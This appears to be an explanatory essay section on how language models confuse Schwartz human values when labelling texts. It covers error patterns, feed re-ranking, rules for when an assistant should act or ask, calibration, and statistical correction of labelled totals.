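*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* reports 21 runs in which models picked the value that each of 1,000 short Russian texts expressed most clearly, along with a second and third choice. The main analysis excludes one run because too many of its answers were unusable. In the other 20, the first choice was right 68.3 per cent of the time, and the right value was among the three choices 89.2 per cent of the time. In the best run, Gemma 4 26B's first choice was right 85.9 per cent of the time.

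In about half the errors, the models chose a value next to the correct one on the Schwartz circle, twice as many as their general tendency to favour certain labels would produce. For several pairs of neighbouring values, almost all the errors replaced the same value with the other.

| Value in the text | Value the models chose instead | How often | How often the reverse happened |
|---|---|---|---|
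| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

If someone writes 100 texts that express concern for everyone (universalism), a model with the average error rate will misread about 30 of them as concern for the writer's own circle (benevolence), though chance could make it anywhere from 21 to 38. With 10,000 such texts, the model would misread between 28.6 and 30.4 per cent, so reading more texts makes the error rate more consistent but doesn't reduce it.

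The mistake can also change which value comes first. Suppose half of a user's 100 texts express universalism and half express benevolence. In the study, the average rate of correct answers was 47.5 per cent for universalism texts and 81.8 per cent for benevolence texts. At these rates and the study's average error rates, a model would find universalism in about 25 texts and benevolence in about 56. Universalism would have to make up more than 81 per cent of the texts before the model ranked it first.

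Some of these errors may come from a misunderstanding of the value names, and definitions might prevent them. The prompt listed the ten values without defining them, and in ordinary English "benevolence" includes kindness to strangers. But the texts were probably clearer and easier to label than everyday messages. Two other models had both labelled 43,165 texts, and the researchers kept only the third or so on which the two models agreed, then took the highest-scoring texts for each value.

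### Ten values or four groups

Universalism and benevolence both belong to self-transcendence, so confusing them does no harm if a system uses only the four higher-order groups. The models put 82 per cent of the texts in the right group, and their estimates of each group's overall share were closer still. They overestimated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points, underestimated conservation by 3.0 points and self-transcendence by 1.8 points, and got self-enhancement nearly right.

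The design of the test helped keep these shifts small. Models put about 17 per cent of the texts in the wrong group, but many of these errors cancelled out because the dataset had 100 texts for every value. Real users' texts aren't balanced in this way. If someone writes only about duty and custom, every text put in the wrong group lowers the total for conservation, and no other errors offset the loss.

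The drift towards openness to change also appears in other studies. *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data* (Milkova and Rudnev, 2026) compared GPT-4's labels with those of three experts on posts from VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. GPT-4 assigned openness to change, instead of any group the experts had chosen, to about 10 per cent of the posts they had labelled conservation and 10 per cent of those they had labelled self-transcendence. Fewer than 2 per cent of the experts' openness posts went to either of those groups. When people wrote that they wanted to be healthy, for instance, the experts labelled the posts as a wish for security, while GPT-4 seemed to classify them as self-improvement.

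Experts have leanings of their own, and Milkova and Rudnev treat the experts' labels as a benchmark rather than the truth. But the model in the month-long chatbot study also overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition when compared with people's own questionnaire answers. An assistant with this leaning would tend to offer novelty and independence to people who prefer stability.

### A different model, a different profile

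Replacing the model can change the errors completely. In the Russian study, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B read universalism as benevolence 80 per cent of the time. SOLAR 10.7B read hedonism as stimulation 71 per cent of the time, so it would usually misclassify a user who likes good food and long baths as a thrill-seeker. Granite 3.3 8B read stimulation as hedonism 66 per cent of the time. Models from the same family were no more alike in their errors than models from different families, so a company that has tested one version of a model still has to test the next.

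Models also differ in how often they assign any value to a text. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) had people from 14 language and country groups write morals for short plot summaries, then had two models label the 588 morals with the ten Schwartz values. GPT-4o assigned no value to 35.9 per cent of the morals, compared with 4.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The two models disagreed less than these figures suggest. Over a larger set that included morals written by models, they gave the same yes-or-no answer 85.3 per cent of the time, and they largely agreed on which values were most common. They may differ mainly in their threshold for answering yes. Still, with ten values to judge per moral, they differed on about one and a half on average. Wu and Piper had no human labels to show which threshold was better. One person wrote the moral "Fate always finds you", which a careful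 reader might well leave unlabelled.

A difference in threshold between models does little harm when a system only compares texts labelled by the same model, but it matters a great deal if the system applies a fixed rule, such as treating a value as important to a user once it appears in a fifth of their messages. Under that rule, changing the model could change which values the system treats as important to many users, even if their messages stayed the same.

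Labelling errors can also lead researchers to wrong conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best of these models, about 31 per cent of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. Where there was a real difference between groups, a researcher could make it appear to run the other way in 68.3 per cent of cases by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt. The models are now old, and most of the tasks had nothing to do with values. But labelling accuracy explained only a small part of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, so newer models may not remove that risk.

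### Re-ranking a social media feed

Some uses can tolerate many of these errors. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used value labels to reorder people's feeds on X. GPT-4o rates each post from 0 to 6 on the 19 Schwartz values. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more), and the program calculates

score of a post = sum over the 19 values of (weight × rating).

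Suppose a user sets caring to 1, achievement to −0.5 and everything else to 0. A post about looking after a sick neighbour, rated 5 for caring, scores 5. A post in which someone thanks their family for helping them win an award, rated 2 for caring and 6 for achievement, scores 2 − 3 = −1 and drops down the feed.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues validated GPT-4o's ratings on 4,562 of the posts that Epstein and colleagues had collected. The model's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average, compared with 1.07 points for a single person, though the model did slightly worse than a single person on stimulation, hedonism and achievement. As with the earlier figures from these data, a smaller average difference does not show that the model is better than a person at identifying values.

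The researchers then tested whether users noticed the difference. In the first experiment, 141 Americans saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's usual order and one ranked by a value that was important to them according to the PVQ-RR. They correctly told them apart 76.1 per cent of the time. If people guessed whenever they didn't recognise the feed, they recognised it in about 52 per cent of trials and guessed correctly in half of the rest. They were right 89.7 per cent of the time for caring, but did no better than chance for conformity–interpersonal (47.1 per cent).

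In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their feed 72.6 per cent of the time if they had changed one slider and 61.5 per cent if they had changed several. By the same reasoning, the second figure means real recognition in only 23 per cent of trials. A feed also only has to differ visibly from the usual one to be recognisable, even if some posts are labelled inaccurately.

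The sliders also provide rare evidence about how people's values relate to what they want from a particular system. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the average correlation between a person's settings and their questionnaire scores was 0.39. Some of the gap must be noise, since people were using the controls for the first time. But someone can also value achievement in their own life without wanting to read about other people's promotions. A system given everyone's exact questionnaire scores would still have set many of the sliders wrong.

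Feed ranking avoids that problem because users state what they want, and the model only has to judge what posts express. Mistakes also do little harm, because users can scroll past an irrelevant post or move a slider if they dislike the whole feed. By contrast, an assistant that declines a meeting with a child's school has to infer what the parent wants. It takes a single action, so its error isn't averaged out over many, and it may never receive a correction.

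Directional errors can still do harm in a feed. If the model tends to label universalism as benevolence, a user who asks for more posts about equality will miss some of them without knowing it. On a platform with millions of users, the same bias would slightly reduce how many posts expressing that value everyone sees.

### When to act and when to ask

A system that isn't sure what its user wants can act on its best guess or ask first. If asking always produces the right answer, the choice depends on three quantities. The system should act only if

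chance of error × loss from an error < cost of asking.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of this rule. Its system lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it calculates how much the possible answers would improve its final choice on average. It asks the best question if the improvement outweighs the burden on the user. When an answer would remove all doubt about what the user wants, the improvement is exactly the chance of error times the loss, which gives the simpler rule.

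The table applies that rule to two instructions from earlier examples. The numbers are invented. Losses are in minutes of the user's time, and answering a question takes the user one minute.

| Instruction and new case | Possible action | Chance of error | Loss | Chance × loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline all meetings on Fridays; an optional webinar, with a recording | Decline it | 20% | 3 | 0.6 | Act |
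| Clean up my desktop; photographs of a former partner | Delete them permanently | 20% | 3,000 | 600 | Ask |
| Clean up my desktop; the same photographs | Move them to a folder | 20% | 2 | 0.4 | Act |

The system is equally unsure in all three rows. For the webinar, it can act if the chance of error is below one in three. To delete the photographs without asking, it would need a chance of error below one in 3,000. No model in the Russian study came close to that error rate, even on the easier task of naming the value in a text. Moving the photographs to a folder solves the problem without better inference, because the user can undo the move.

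The rule depends on the probability that the action is wrong, which differs from a value detector's error rate because a wrong label can lead to the right action by luck, and a correct label can lead to the wrong action if the writer doesn't hold the value or the value doesn't determine what to do in that case.

The result changes when the decision is repeated. Suppose the webinar takes place every Friday for a year. If the system has misunderstood what the user wants, it will make the same mistake 52 times. The expected loss is therefore 0.2 × 3 × 52, or about 31 minutes, which one question at the start would prevent. A system that considers each small decision separately will never ask, so a directional error can continue indefinitely.

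The burden of asking also varies. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study a person who oversees several AI agents at once. They describe two coding agents that stop at the same time, one to ask which time zone defines a business day and the other to ask whether customers can combine two discounts. Each question delays the answer to the other, so an agent can't work out the burden of asking from its own task alone. In simulations, a policy that took these delays into account reduced total costs by 18 to 31 per cent on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

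Answers can also be wrong, so *CAPTURE* (2026) adds the chance of a wrong answer to the burden of asking. If a hurried user has a 5 per cent chance of misreading the question about the photographs and tapping "delete", the expected loss after asking is still 150 minutes. Asking is much better than deleting on a guess, but moving the files is better than either.

### How sure the system should be

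The rule works only if the system's confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that when it gives a 20 per cent chance of error, it is wrong about 20 per cent of the time. One way to estimate confidence is to run the model several times and see how often it repeats its answer. This estimate can be misleading, as Milkova and Rudnev's study shows. They had GPT-4 judge five times whether a post expressed a given value, and compared the results with the majority view of three experts. The table gives averages over the ten values.

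| GPT-4 assigns the value if | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 runs find it | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| At least 4 of 5 runs find it | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| All 5 runs find it | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Even when all five runs found a value, the experts confirmed it only 58 per cent of the time, and only 29 per cent of the time for universalism. Runs can agree and still be wrong, because a model with a consistent leaning repeats its mistakes. Some of the disputed posts were hard for the experts too, who often disagreed with one another (average kappa 0.30), which is another reason the system should not treat its inferences as certain.

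The last row also shows that a system that *abstains* from labelling a post unless all five runs agree makes fewer false claims, but misses 41 per cent of the values the experts found, compared with 11 per cent under the majority rule. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to the cases it leaves out. A researcher can send them to a human reader, and an assistant can ask the user. An assistant that does neither has to follow the instruction literally, which may be the mistake that abstaining was meant to prevent.

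The system can better estimate its chance of error from its own record. If it estimated a 20 per cent chance of error for each of 200 decisions and users reversed 70 of them, it should use 35 per cent in similar cases. For the webinar, this raises the expected loss from 0.6 to 1.05 minutes, so the system should ask the user. This method only works if users notice the errors. The corrected figure is also still an average over users, so it will be too low for people with unusual priorities.

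Researchers can also reduce the errors themselves. In a later paper, *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) repeatedly revised their prompts after studying the model's mistakes, which reduced false attributions and brought the labels closer to those of experts. They also used recurring mistakes to decide which labels an expert should check. This directly addresses directional errors, because recurring errors are easy to find. But the revised prompt may not suit a model with different biases.

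### Correcting a total

A researcher who wants to know how common a value is can correct the model's total without correcting each label. The simplest method, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for a related problem, is

corrected share = model's share in all texts − model's average error in a human-labelled sample.

Suppose a model labels 27 per cent of 10,000 posts as expressing benevolence. In a random sample of 500 of those posts, the model applies the label to 130 and people apply it to 95. The model therefore overcounts by 35 in 500, or 7 percentage points, and subtracting this from 27 per cent gives a corrected share of 20 per cent. This correction removes directional errors even when their cause is unknown.

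How much the model contributes depends on how many individual posts it gets wrong. If the 35 extra labels came from 50 posts where only the model found benevolence and 15 where only people did, the corrected share would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone would give 19 per cent with a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the model's 10,000 labels would add very little.

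Baumann and colleagues found something similar in their much larger test. Researchers using 100 human labels and no model labels would have reported a false effect about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 per cent if they mixed human and model labels without correction. Correction methods brought the rate of false effects down to normal levels but raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points.

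Newer methods use the human labels more efficiently. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the model's probabilities for each label, rather than only its top choice, helps. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes collecting more labels from the demographic groups whose judgements the model predicts worst. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) also correct for errors in the human labels. Experts check a random part of the human-labelled sample, and their checks are used to correct first the human labels and then the model's. When the uncorrected human labels were informative, this reduced the error of the final estimate by 10 to 17 per cent compared with using only the experts' labels.

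For subjective tasks, Chew and Williams define the correct label as the one the experts' procedure would produce. Corrected totals are therefore better estimates of the values people express, but no closer to the values they hold. The correction also doesn't identify which of the 10,000 posts the model misread, so the method is valuable to a political scientist but nearly useless to an assistant interpreting a single message, unless the user has already corrected enough of the assistant's decisions to serve as the sample.

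### Asking well

Of these remedies, only asking gives the system new information about the particular case, and there is some evidence that language models can ask efficiently. Dong and colleagues tested their method on tasks that included guessing an animal, worth 1 point, and diagnosing an illness, worth 10. It matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned those alternatives separately for each task.

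*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to a simulated household robot that cooks for users with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. The robot satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences, leaving over 40 per cent unmet. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. A system that always asked also did slightly worse than the new method, so choosing the right questions mattered more than asking many.

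The method asked fewer questions, as it should, when users could easily correct an answer afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way. At higher levels of reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions and seemed to spend the extra effort improving its answer to a request it might have misunderstood. Better reasoning therefore does not by itself make a system ask when it should. Language models played the users in these experiments, and real users may ignore questions or lose patience.

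The system also has to choose what to ask about. If it asks "Should I accept the school's meeting on Friday?", it doesn't need to infer any values, but the answer covers only one case. Asking "Why do you keep Fridays free?" could settle many cases, but people often work out their reasons only when asked, and the reason they give may not be the one that matters to them. A sensible compromise is to ask about the case and then check how widely the answer applies, for example by asking whether the same goes for all meetings about the child.

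### Eliciting values by interview

The second question could be extended into an interview. In 2024, Klingefjord and two colleagues proposed that a language model interview people about what matters to them in particular situations. An interview covers subjects that everyday messages leave out, and it lets people attach conditions to their values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to see societal security and caring only in political posts. People can't express that condition with 19 sliders.

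They consider it an open question how such an interview should guide people's reflection. This matters because, in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a short conversation with a language model changed people's reported priorities only temporarily. An interview could produce a detailed and sincere account that the person would not give the next day. Repeating a few of the questions a week later would reveal this. A stronger test would use the interview to predict the person's later decisions, and compare its accuracy with that of a system that had asked only about a few typical cases.
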